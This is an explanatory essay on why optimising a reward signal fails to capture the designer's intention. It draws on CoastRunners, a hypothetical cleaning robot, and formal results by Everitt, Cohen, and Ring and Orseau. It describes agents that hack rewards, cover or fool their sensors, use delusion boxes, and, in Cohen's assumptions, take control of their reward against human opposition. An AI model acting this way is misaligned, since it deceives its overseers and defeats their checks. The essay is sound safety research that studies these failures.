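# Why optimising a reward signal does not give access to the intention behind it

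## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts in an environment, such as a game, a room or a piece of software, and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, a training algorithm changes the system's behaviour so that it receives more reward. Engineers have used this method to build programs that beat top human players at Go and poker. They now also use it to make large language models better at mathematics and coding, after those models have learned from huge amounts of internet text.

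The people who choose the rewards want something from the system, such as a tidy house or code that does what its user needs, but the system receives only numbers. There is a fairly simple argument that a system which becomes very good at raising these numbers neither learns what the people wanted nor ends up serving it, unless somebody supplies something that the numbers do not contain.

### Rewards, policies and proxies

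Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, explain the method with a home robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot receives positive rewards for progress towards a goal, such as getting the mug into the sink, and negative rewards for failures, such as breaking it. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, treat a policy as a function from states to actions, so it gives the robot one action for each situation it can be in. A policy's value is the total reward that a robot following it can expect to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training searches for policies with high value.

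An optimiser is any process that selects behaviour by how high it scores. The training algorithm is an optimiser. So is a planning program that predicts the score of each available action and takes the best one. The training algorithm, however, keeps what scored well without having any beliefs, and the policy it produces may not do any scoring itself.

The intended objective is what the designer wants to be true of the world, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses $r^*$ for the true reward, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes and is too complex for anyone to codify exactly. The agent does not know $r^*$, so it optimises a different function, $\hat{r}$, which approximates $r^*$ more or less well. A proxy is a quantity, such as $\hat{r}$, that an agent optimises in place of the intended objective.

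The best-known example of a proxy going wrong comes from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI company OpenAI reported it in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

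The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was about 20 percent higher than human players' scores.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes the case with two reward functions, one that the agent observes and one that matches the designers' intent. The two agree on most routes through the game, but in the loop the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. The paper adds that the true reward might depend on the boat's final position or its finishing time, according to what the designers had in mind. The points do not show which of these the designers intended.

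Google DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a partial reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn, and notes that this reward changed the optimal policy to going in circles. If circling is optimal, poor training doesn't explain it, and a better training algorithm would only have arrived at it more reliably. This case is one agent in one video game, and OpenAI says in the same post that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well, so an account of the problem also has to explain the successes.

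### A cleaning robot and its camera

In a simpler, made-up example, a robot looks after one room. A camera on the wall photographs the floor, and a program scores each photograph from 0 to 1 for how clean the floor looks. That score is the reward signal, also called the measurement. The owner wants the room to be clean. The intended value in the table is what each result would be worth to her if she knew everything about it.

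| Action | Camera score | Intended value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the dirt | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clean the room | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hide the dirt under a rug | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Cover the lens with a photograph of a clean room | 1.0 | 0 |

Cleaning the room misses a few crumbs, so it gets 0.9 in both columns. Using the rug hides those crumbs too, so the robot earns slightly more from the camera, but the room is still dirty and the owner gains only a floor she can walk on. Covering the lens leaves all the dirt in place and deprives her of a working camera, so she is worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

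Dharna and colleagues imagine a robot that has to minimise visible clutter and does so by putting things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Researchers have long used examples like this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) imagined an office robot rewarded for an absence of messes, which might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something it cannot see through.

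Hiding the dirt and covering the lens are different kinds of failure. With the rug, the camera works exactly as its maker intended and gives an accurate picture of the visible floor; the trouble is that the visible floor is not the whole room. With the photograph, the robot has interfered with the instrument. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless put both kinds under one heading, reward corruption: any difference between the reward that the agent receives and the reward that the intended objective would assign. Formally, they write the observed reward in a state $s$ as

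$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)),$$

where $\dot{R}$ is the true reward and $C_s$ is a function describing what happens to it in that state. When the robot leaves the dirt or cleans the room, $C_s$ changes nothing. When it covers the lens, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1.

Corruption in this sense is worse than ordinary noise. If a camera sometimes reads a little high and sometimes a little low, the average over many photographs is about right. A covered lens gives 1.0 every time, so averaging doesn't remove the error. Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits a gap between the proxy and the intended objective, scoring high on the proxy while failing the objective.

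### What a reward of 7 means

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 7. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that this number means nothing on its own. They borrow the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. For example, "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. On their account, a reward is a form whose meaning is a preference over policies, or a ranking of ways to behave.

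A reward number carries little information by itself. Multiplying every camera score in the table by 10 and subtracting 3 gives the four actions rewards of −2, 6, 6.5 and 7, in the table's order, and a robot that picks the highest number still makes the same choice. On this scale 7 is the reward for covering the lens, but on another it could be the reward for leaving the dirt. The general result comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility, on which Abel and Ho draw. If a preference satisfies the theory's axioms, the numbers that represent it are unique only up to an affine transformation, which means that multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change how the options rank.

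A ranking has to belong to somebody. In the thought experiment from the earlier paper by Abel and colleagues, it belongs to a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. She has to decide what the task is and then construct a reward function that conveys it. Bob gets only the reward function. Alice may know every detail of the environment, far more than Bob can perceive or represent, and may have defined the task in terms of those details.

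The same paper contains a proof that some tasks cannot be expressed by any standard reward function, in which the reward depends only on the current situation. The cleaning robot's problem is more basic. The column of intended values is a valid reward function, and a robot that maximised it would clean, but the owner has only a camera, which does not output those values.

The camera's scores are highest for covering the lens, followed by hiding the dirt, cleaning it up, and leaving it. The owner most wants the dirt cleaned up, then hidden, then left, with the covered lens last. If the content of a reward function is whatever ranking results from maximising it, then the content of the camera's scores is a preference for a covered lens, which nobody in the example holds. Inferring what the owner wants from the scores requires knowing why she chose this measurement and what it misses, and the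 scores do not include those facts.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) distinguish the message, which is the reward as sent, from the referent, which is the state of the world that the sender meant to report on. They consider an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from its observations, and find that it can never tell the two apart. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

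*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a lay account of the work in The Conversation, describes a box that displays a number and a camera that reads it. The agent can slip a piece of paper with a different number between the two. If it does, its reward matches the number on the paper instead of the one on the box, and from then on the agent concentrates on the number that reaches the camera. This is like the earlier example of the photograph over the lens, except that here the agent has run something like an experiment to find out what its reward depends on.

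### The argument in four premises

1. All the information about the goal that training supplies arrives through the measurement.
2. Many different intended objectives fit the same measurements.
3. An optimiser of the measurement ranks actions by the measurement, whatever it believes about the intended objective.
4. Stronger optimisation finds the actions on which the two rankings differ.

The conclusion is that optimising the measurement is not enough to recover the intended objective or to serve it dependably, so somebody has to add something from outside the measurement.

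For the cleaning robot, the premise about information is that the training data contains the camera scores but not the intended values. This premise applies only to training on rewards. A designer could first give the robot a library of books on housekeeping, and the robot might learn a great deal from them about what owners want. That is consistent with the argument, because the library is a source of information outside the reward training.

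The first two rows of the table show how many intentions can fit the same scores. A robot that has only ever left the dirt or cleaned it up has seen scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Those scores fit an owner who wants a clean floor, one who wants a floor that photographs well, and one who collects high camera scores. Trying the rug would not help the robot decide among them, because the camera would return 0.95 whichever owner it had. Everitt and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for the case where nothing limits how the observed reward may differ from the true one.

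Premise 3 is true more or less by definition, since optimising a measurement means ranking actions by it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log real measures of the task separately from the training reward, because the policy optimises the reward they implemented rather than the intent they imagined. One of its examples is a language model that learns to write long explanations because the program scoring it associates length with quality. Amodei and colleagues write that, from the agent's point of view, an exploitable flaw in the reward is not a bug but part of how the environment works. Most of the dispute over this premise is about which real systems optimise their measurement, which a definition cannot establish.

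The last premise introduces the harm, and the table shows how large it is. An optimiser's strength here is the number of actions it can find. An optimiser that finds only the first two actions chooses to clean, and the owner gets 0.9. One that also finds the rug chooses that instead, which raises the camera score by 0.05 and lowers the intended value by 0.7. Finding the photograph raises the camera score by another 0.05 and removes the remaining 0.2. In total, the robot has gained 0.1 on the proxy, while the owner has lost all the value of cleaning. This also explains why proxies often work, since the two columns agree on the actions that a weak optimiser finds.

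*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an exact condition for when two rankings conflict and illustrates it with another household example. A robot can clean any set of rooms in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy and the true reward are hackable exactly when, for some two sets of rooms, the true reward ranks one strictly higher and the proxy ranks the other strictly higher. In one version, the proxy assigns 1 to cleaning the attic and 0 to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, while the true rewards are 1 and 2.

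The same test applies to the camera, where four actions make six pairs. The two columns agree on two pairs, leaving versus cleaning and leaving versus hiding, and disagree on the other four. A reversed pair does not by itself mean that anything bad will happen, since the optimiser may never reach the relevant action. Premise 4 is the separate claim that stronger optimisation does reach such actions.

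### Knowing the intention and being guided by it

"Access" to the intention can mean two things. Informational access is being able to work out the intended objective from the available data. Motivational access is having one's behaviour selected or guided by that objective. Either can exist without the other. For example, an employee may know what her employer wants but do something else to earn a bonus, or she may be devoted to her employer but misunderstand her instructions.

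Everitt and colleagues define two agents that separate these cleanly. Both have the same beliefs $b$, a probability distribution over the possible environments $\mu$, including what the true reward is and how it becomes corrupted. One chooses the policy that maximises expected true reward, and the other the policy that maximises expected observed reward:

$$\pi^{\text{CR}} = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\mu b(\mu)\,\dot{G}(\mu,\pi), \qquad \pi^{\text{RL}} = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\mu b(\mu)\,\hat{G}(\mu,\pi).$$

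Here $\dot{G}$ is the total true reward that a policy can expect to earn in an environment, and $\hat{G}$ is the total observed reward it can expect. The agents differ only in which reward they add up.

Suppose both agents are in the room with the camera, and both give probability $p$ to the hypothesis that the camera score is exactly what the owner wants and $1-p$ to the intended values in the table. For the agent that maximises true reward, cleaning is worth 0.9 under either hypothesis. Covering the lens is worth 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so $p$ on average. The rug is never the best option, so the agent cleans as long as $p$ is below 0.9. If $p$ is 0.95, it covers the lens because it has drawn the wrong conclusion about what the owner wants, even though it has the right aim.

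The agent that maximises observed reward covers the lens for every value of $p$. It does so even at $p = 0$, when it knows the owner's values exactly and could reproduce the right-hand column of the table.

The first two premises, that information arrives only through the measurement and that many intentions fit it, are about informational access. They explain how an agent could come to hold the mistaken belief at $p = 0.95$. Premise 3 is about motivational access, and it applies fully even to an agent that has nothing left to learn. The premise about stronger optimisation concerns how much is lost when motivational access is missing. The loss is zero while the search stays within the first two rows and 0.9 when it reaches the last.

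Providing one kind of access may therefore do nothing for the other. The owner could tell the robot that she wants the dirt gone and the camera left alone, and the robot would then have that information. But if training kept selecting behaviour by camera score, it would still favour covering the lens.

The same distinction applies to the remedies that OpenAI proposed for the boat. One was to have the agent imitate people playing the game, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. This supplies information about what players want, and it also stops training from selecting behaviour by points. Another was to have people judge the quality of whole episodes, and Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. These judgements also supply information, but they change the boat's behaviour only if training selects by them.

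The third proposal was to train the agent on many similar games and have it infer a common-sense reward function, because the goal of a racing game is typically to finish the race. This replaces the score with a guess about the intention, and the guess can be wrong. For example, an agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little in a new setting where the consequences are worse.

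## Why the same rewards fit many different intentions

If the cleaning robot's training covers only leaving the dirt and cleaning it up, at least three explanations of its rewards fit every score it has received: "the room is clean", "no dirt is visible" and "the number is high".

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows how much the robot can learn from this. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and some data $D$,

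$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)}.$$

The last fraction compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data. Here it equals 1, so training does not change the odds. If "the room is clean" started out twice as likely as "no dirt is visible", it will still be twice as likely after a million photographs of floors that the robot has cleaned or left alone.

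If the robot swept dirt under the rug, the camera would still give it a high score, so the robot could rule out that the score depends on the room being clean. But the owner may still want a clean room and have a camera that cannot see under rugs. To learn her wishes from the scores, the robot also needs a belief about how the scores relate to her wishes, and if that belief is wrong, a wrong belief about her wishes can still fit the scores.

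### A model with two unknowns

The model by Everitt and colleagues starts from a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an environment in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Each environment $\mu$ in the model also has a true reward function $\dot{R}$ and a corruption function $C_s$, both unknown to the agent. The agent sees only the states it visits and the observed rewards $\hat{R}(s)$. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

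The agent knows that its environment belongs to some class $\mathcal{M}$, but it doesn't know which one it is in. Any assumption about the reward makes this class smaller. For example, if the designers can guarantee that nothing will ever cover the lens, the class excludes every environment with a covered lens.

Regret measures how much true reward a policy misses, compared with the best policy for somebody who knew which environment this was. If $\dot{G}_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $t$ steps, then

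$$\text{Reg}(\mu,\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \dot{G}_t(\mu,\pi') - \dot{G}_t(\mu,\pi).$$

The worst-case regret of a policy is its largest regret in any environment of the class. This measure is pessimistic because high regret in a single environment makes it high, however unlikely that environment is.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Suppose the class of possible environments contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, with rewards on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1. In a result named after the No Free Lunch theorems in optimisation, Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy then has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. Even an agent that studies its rewards carefully can therefore do no better than halve that regret.

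1. Take any environment $\mu$ and build a mirror image of it, $\mu^-$, with the same states, actions and movements between states. Flip the true reward, so that $\dot{R}^-(s) = 1 - \dot{R}(s)$. The best states are now the worst.

2. Adjust the corruption to match, with $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The observed reward in the mirror image is then
$$C^-_s(\dot{R}^-(s)) = C_s(1-(1-\dot{R}(s))) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)) = \hat{R}(s),$$
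which is the observed reward in the original. Since the class contains all such functions, the mirror image belongs to it.

3. The agent sees the same states and the same rewards, with the same probabilities, in both environments. Its histories are identical, so it behaves identically.

4. In every state the two true rewards add up to 1. Over $t$ steps, therefore, $\dot{G}_t(\mu,\pi) + \dot{G}_t(\mu^-,\pi) = t$.

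5. Write $G$ for what the policy earns in the original, and $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ for the most and least that any policy could earn there. The policy's regret in the original is $G_{\max} - G$. In the mirror image it earns $t - G$ and the best possible total is $t - G_{\min}$, so its regret is $G - G_{\min}$.

6. These two regrets add up to $G_{\max} - G_{\min}$ whatever the policy does, so at least one of them is half of that or more. But $G_{\max} - G_{\min}$ is also the largest regret that any policy could have in $\mu$. Choosing the $\mu$ for which it is largest gives the theorem.

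We can illustrate the proof with the cleaning robot's table by adding an "opposite owner", whose values are 1 minus the real owner's.

| Action | Camera score | Value to the owner | Regret with the owner | Value to the opposite owner | Regret with the opposite owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dirt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clean the room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Hide the dirt under a rug | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
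| Cover the lens | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |

The two regrets in each row add up to 0.9, so whatever the robot gains with one owner it loses with the other. The camera scores are the same for both owners, so the robot can't use them to tell which owner it has. The lowest expected regret it can guarantee with either owner is 0.45, which it gets by tossing a coin between cleaning and covering the lens.

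Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Staying in the shower is a bad choice if the shower reward is corrupt, but baking cakes instead is a bad choice if the cake reward is corrupt and the shower reward is correct. A person finds this choice easy because they know about showers and short circuits, and roughly what a house robot is for, but the rewards don't contain this information.

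### Absurd owners and plausible ones

One objection is that the opposite owner is unrealistic. She wants a dirty floor and a photograph over the lens, yet she has installed a camera that gives a dirty floor its lowest score. Everitt and colleagues concede the point. They call the theorem unsurprising, because if every corruption function is possible, there is effectively no connection between the observed reward and the true one. They take this as a reason to specify exactly how the two are related. The theorem therefore shows that an agent needs some assumption about that relationship, but not that a good assumption is hard to find.

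The proof, however, needs only one environment and its mirror image, which is less than the theorem assumes. A milder version of the problem arises for any two environments that produce the same observed rewards. How much the robot could lose depends on how far apart the best actions in the two environments are.

A more believable second owner is testing the camera's software and really does want high scores, so her values are the camera scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0. Cleaning the room is the best action for the first owner and falls only 0.1 short of the best for her, while covering the lens is best for her but falls 0.9 short for the first owner. The robot still can't tell which of them it works for, but cleaning suits both fairly well, so underdetermination doesn't always lead to a large loss. A robot that aims for the intended value can choose an action that is acceptable under every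 hypothesis it considers plausible, whereas one that maximises the camera score has no reason to look for such an action.

Everitt and colleagues rejected the modest assumption that the true reward never differs from the observed reward by more than some small amount, because all of their own examples violate it. The boat in the lagoon and the robot in the shower both receive high observed reward but little or no true reward. In the table above, covering the lens produces a gap of 1 between the two rewards, the largest possible.

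### Two Bayesian agents in an easy world

Everitt and colleagues then tried assumptions that rule out most of the absurd cases. The designers have made certain states safe, so that the observed reward there is always correct, and at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can stay in any state. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least one half, and a similar condition holds at all other reward levels. Everitt and colleagues make the world this easy because a failure in it is more informative, and they don't claim that it is realistic.

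They put two agents into this world, the one that maximises expected observed reward and the one that maximises expected true reward. Both are Bayesian, meaning that they begin with a prior, a probability for each environment they might be in, and update it by Bayes' rule. As long as at least two states may be corrupt, some class of environments meets all the assumptions and yet gives both agents a worst-case regret that approaches

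$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

per step in the long run, where $n$ is the number of risky states. For large $n$ this is close to the worst result possible.

Suppose ten risky states display rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. An agent that maximises observed reward visits them all and settles in the state that displays 1.0. Suppose that state is really worth 0.1, the state that displays 0.1 is really worth 1.0, and the other eight displays are accurate. The agent then collects 0.1 at every step when it could have collected 1.0, a loss of $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$ per step.

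The agent that maximises true reward doesn't avoid this, even though it treats the displays only as evidence. Once it has visited all ten states, its prior determines which one it prefers. Suppose its prior makes perfect scores likely to be corrupt, so it settles in the state that displays 0.9. The same ten displays could have come from a world in which that state is one of the two corrupt ones. If its prior discounts high scores so heavily that it prefers the state displaying 0.1, it does badly in a world with no corruption. The safe states don't help, because they all have the minimum reward and visiting one gives the agent no information about any other state. Everitt and colleagues get much better results when an agent can learn a state's reward from somewhere else.

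This is still a worst-case result, showing that the agent fails in at least one possible world. An agent with good grounds for trusting the state that displays 1.0 would usually do well in that state. The result also requires the agent's prior to leave it with one clear favourite, though nearly all priors do. It matters because the second agent has motivational access to the true reward and still does as badly as the other one, since it has no way to find out which displays are wrong.

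### The magic box

The argument by Cohen and colleagues does not depend on corrupt displays or perverse owners. In their example of the box and the camera, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A character-recognition program reads the number from the camera's picture and passes it to the agent as its reward. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained that real reports of how well things are going might contain mistakes, and he wanted to set those aside to see whether any problem remained.

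Two models of the reward fit everything the agent has seen. In the first, the reward equals the number that the box displays. In the second, it equals the number that the camera records. Cohen calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the box is further than the camera from the agent's own computation. Other models could use a number elsewhere along the same route, such as the one sent down the wire after the program has read it. As long as nothing unusual happens, all these numbers are equal, so the past rewards support each model equally.

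Cohen took the two names from the problem of distal content in philosophy. When somebody sees a tree, light travels from the tree to the eye and signals travel from the eye to the brain. It is hard to explain why the resulting thought is about the tree rather than the light or the signals. A similar problem arises with an agent's reward. To the designers, the reward is about the state of the world (the referent), but the agent receives only the message.

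The experiment with the piece of paper distinguishes between the two models. The reward follows the paper, so the proximal model's prediction is correct and the distal model's is wrong. In other experiments of this kind, the agent can also change the camera's image without changing the box, and the reward will again follow the image. The agent can never receive a reward that follows the box while the camera's image shows something else.

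The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen went through in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out thinking the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments that would separate the two models cost it little.
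5. The agent has enough possible actions that some of them would let it take control of its reward, even against opposition.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent, such as the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

The last two assumptions concern how much harm would follow, and the argument about meaning doesn't depend on them. Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a long series of video games. To do well, it has to use its first attempts at each game to work out what earns reward. He doesn't think the second assumption has to be true, and he has designed an idealised agent that violates it, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. The fourth fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because an experiment would use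 up much of the time that matters to it.

This argument skips a step. The agent learns from the experiment with the paper what its reward physically depends on, but not what the people who built the box wanted. A person in the agent's place might well conclude that they had wanted a better world and had set up a camera that paper could fool. Cohen's agent doesn't draw that conclusion, because it chooses its actions by the reward it predicts. In his usage, "the agent believes its reward comes from winning at chess" means the same as "the agent just wants to win at chess".

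For an agent like this, informational and motivational access diverge. If it accepted the distal model, it would try to raise the number on the box, and because the box is always right, it would be trying to improve the world. But the distal model is the one that fails when the agent tests it, so the agent behaves well only while it doesn't know how its reward reaches it.

### The delusion box

Eleven years earlier, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* had studied agents that can tamper with their own observations. A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they arrive, represented by a function $d$ from observations to observations. The agent writes the program for $d$ as part of each action. Initially, $d$ leaves every observation unchanged.

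A reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show it a reward of 1 for ever. It doesn't even have to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having one, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than $P$. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, where the second term generously allows the maximum reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

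$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}.$$

If it expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, it needs to be two-thirds sure, rising to about 91 percent if it expects 0.9.

This agent uses the box because its reward is part of its observations and it acts to make that part high, not because it misunderstands what anyone meant. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that has a goal instead of a reward, defined as a condition on its observations. It uses the box too, once that produces the right observations faster than acting on the environment would. So replacing the number with a written goal does not help if the goal is still about the agent's observations. An agent designed to predict its inputs also uses the box, to make them predictable.

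The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment. It has no lasting use for the box, because observations it writes for itself can't teach it about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally, and their agents need unlimited computing power, so the results are about idealised agents rather than programs anyone could run.

### Would a preference for simplicity help?

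The rewards don't change the odds between the hypotheses, so which one the agent favours depends on the odds it starts with. Those odds might favour the intended reading. Agents in the tradition that Ring and Orseau work in often have a simplicity prior, which gives a hypothesis a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. Under this prior, a hypothesis 20 bits shorter than its rival starts out about a million times more likely.

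For some tasks this works in the designer's favour. Cohen gives chess as a case where his third assumption fails. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than "there is a planet Earth with a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and I get reward when that computer records a win." The agent could hardly test the second hypothesis, because all it can do is move pieces. An agent that plans rationally would assume the simpler hypothesis and play chess.

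The advantage shrinks as the task gets closer to ordinary life. Cohen argues that an agent doing useful work among people has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the hypothesis that its reward follows the camera takes very little extra to express. Cohen and Hutter make the same point in an article in The Decoder, where they write that an agent would need strong innate convictions about seemingly minor details of the world to dismiss one of the two possibilities.

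Simplicity could also favour the unintended goal. For the cleaning robot, "the number is high" takes a few words, while a description of "the room is clean", in the owner's sense, has to cover rugs, cupboards and whether her half-finished jigsaw on the floor counts as a mess. *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*, a page from the Effective Altruism Forum, compares "Do what the supervisor is hoping I'll do", as most people would understand it, with "Do whatever maximizes reward". Cohen says it is important how natural the first is compared with the second. No one has a measurement that settles this for the systems people build.

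A further weakness of a simplicity prior is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a single symbol for "what the owner wants" makes the intended reading very short. In most learning problems this matters little, because enough data will outweigh any fixed advantage the language gives a hypothesis. Here the data never favour either hypothesis, so the advantage remains and the choice of language decides the answer. Choosing a language therefore adds an assumption about what people want that the rewards didn't supply.

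Even a strong prior in favour of the right reading may not last if the agent can run tests and plans far ahead. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of one in a million. Testing it means giving up one full reward, but if the proximal model is right, knowing this would let the agent gain an extra 0.1 at every step. The test is then worth running once the agent expects more than ten million further steps. In Cohen's example of a test that isn't worth running, one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards.

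### What experiments can settle

An agent can sometimes resolve this underdetermination by experiment. Cohen and his interviewers at Hear This Idea discuss an agent trained on a video game in which it has to reach a star that is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. "Reach the star" and "go right" fit its training equally well. If a later level puts the star on the left, the agent can try one of them, see whether a reward arrives, and correct itself. This works because the two hypotheses predict different rewards on that level. But the agent must still be receiving rewards, and many systems don't receive any after training.

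The cleaning robot's problem is different because its hypotheses about the owner predict the same rewards, so the robot cannot tell them apart by trying the four actions, however many times it does so.

The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes an extreme case in which the agent never sees its reward. Even if the agent knows exactly how its actions affect the world and can reverse all of them, it may have no way to learn which of two reward hypotheses is true. Suppose a room has two buttons, and one hypothesis assigns all the value to the left button while the other assigns it all to the right. If pressing the buttons has no visible effect, the agent can't learn which one matters, however many times it presses them. The camera example is less extreme because the robot sees some reward numbers, but those numbers also don't show whether the owner cares about dirt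 under the rug.

One of Cohen's interviewers suggested that the designers run the experiment themselves. They would occasionally put paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent, perhaps by pressing a button, that those rewards don't count. But then a slightly longer version of the proximal model fits all the data: the reward is the number the camera sees, so long as nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks that enough tricks like this might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like somebody to find out. That would strengthen the prior against the proximal model, but it wouldn't provide an observation that refutes it.

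The robot might also hide the dirt under the rug and watch the owner's face. This is a better experiment because her reaction depends on what she wants. It also uses evidence from outside the camera, so it is consistent with the argument that the camera's scores alone are not enough. But the robot then has to work out what her reaction refers to. Cohen describes a chatbot that treats remarks like "perfect, that's great" as its sign of success. The remark reaches the chatbot through something physical, such as a microphone, so the chatbot still has to work out whether its goal is to satisfy the speaker or to have the microphone pick up those words. A second source of evidence still helps if it goes wrong in different situations from the first, but how much depends on what the robot may assume about both.

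### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents a similar puzzle. Kripke imagines somebody who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so the right answer by her own past meaning is 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both operations, just as every score the robot has received fits several possible owners with different intentions. But Kripke's sceptic goes further and claims that no fact about her, even in her own mind, makes it true that she meant plus. The argument about rewards can grant that there is a fact about what the owner wants. The owner may have thought about rugs before she bought the camera, and may know that she wants the dirt gone.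 The robot lacks access to that fact, but other evidence or a well-founded assumption could provide that access.

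## What evaluators cannot see

An evaluator is whoever or whatever produces the reward, and a human evaluator also works from a measurement. The owner could rate the robot's work herself instead of using the camera's scoring program. But if she is out all day and rates the room from the photographs, dirt under the rug or a picture over the lens can mislead her too. The reward can then still differ from the intended objective, even though she knows what she wants.

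OpenAI ran into this in 2017, in an early experiment on learning from human ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recounts that evaluators gave a simulated robot hand positive feedback because they believed it had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of it. The evaluators wanted the right thing and rated honestly, but they misjudged what had happened.

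### The pointers problem

People care about many things they can't observe. For example, a woman may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, although she will never find out. The friend's happiness is a latent variable, meaning something in the woman's model of the world that she doesn't observe directly. Even a tree is a latent variable, because the eye receives only light and the brain infers the tree.

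The alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from this fact. He models a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses actions to maximise her expected utility, $E[u(X)]$. $X$ stands for all the variables in her model of the world, most of them latent, and $u$ for how much she values each way they could turn out. A system meant to help her has to work out what in the world, or in its own model, corresponds to the variables in hers. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because her concepts work like pointers to things outside her head. Some of them may point to nothing, as when someone wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy.

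In his main example, a system tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures from possible worlds and asking her to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is taking place in a country that the news rarely covers, and in another it is not. She would much prefer the second world, but she ranks the two about equally unless the pictures include evidence of the killing. Any mass graves she does see are probably in pictures of news broadcasts, and she ranks those worlds low. The system may infer that she wants atrocities kept out of the news.

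The system could ask her to rank its possible actions instead of pictures. That would work if she could predict everything each action would lead to, but people usually can't, particularly when the system understands the world better than they do.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, separates several difficulties in this example. One is that valuing a state of the world differs from valuing one's own estimate of it. The person in the example wants there to be no genocide, but her rankings reflect only how good she believes each world to be. Demski gives the example of a system meant to reduce depression, which could raise people's estimates by convincing them that depression had been cured. He thinks people should want the system's estimate of depression to track actual depression. If they only required it to agree with their own estimate, the system could achieve that by changing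 their minds.

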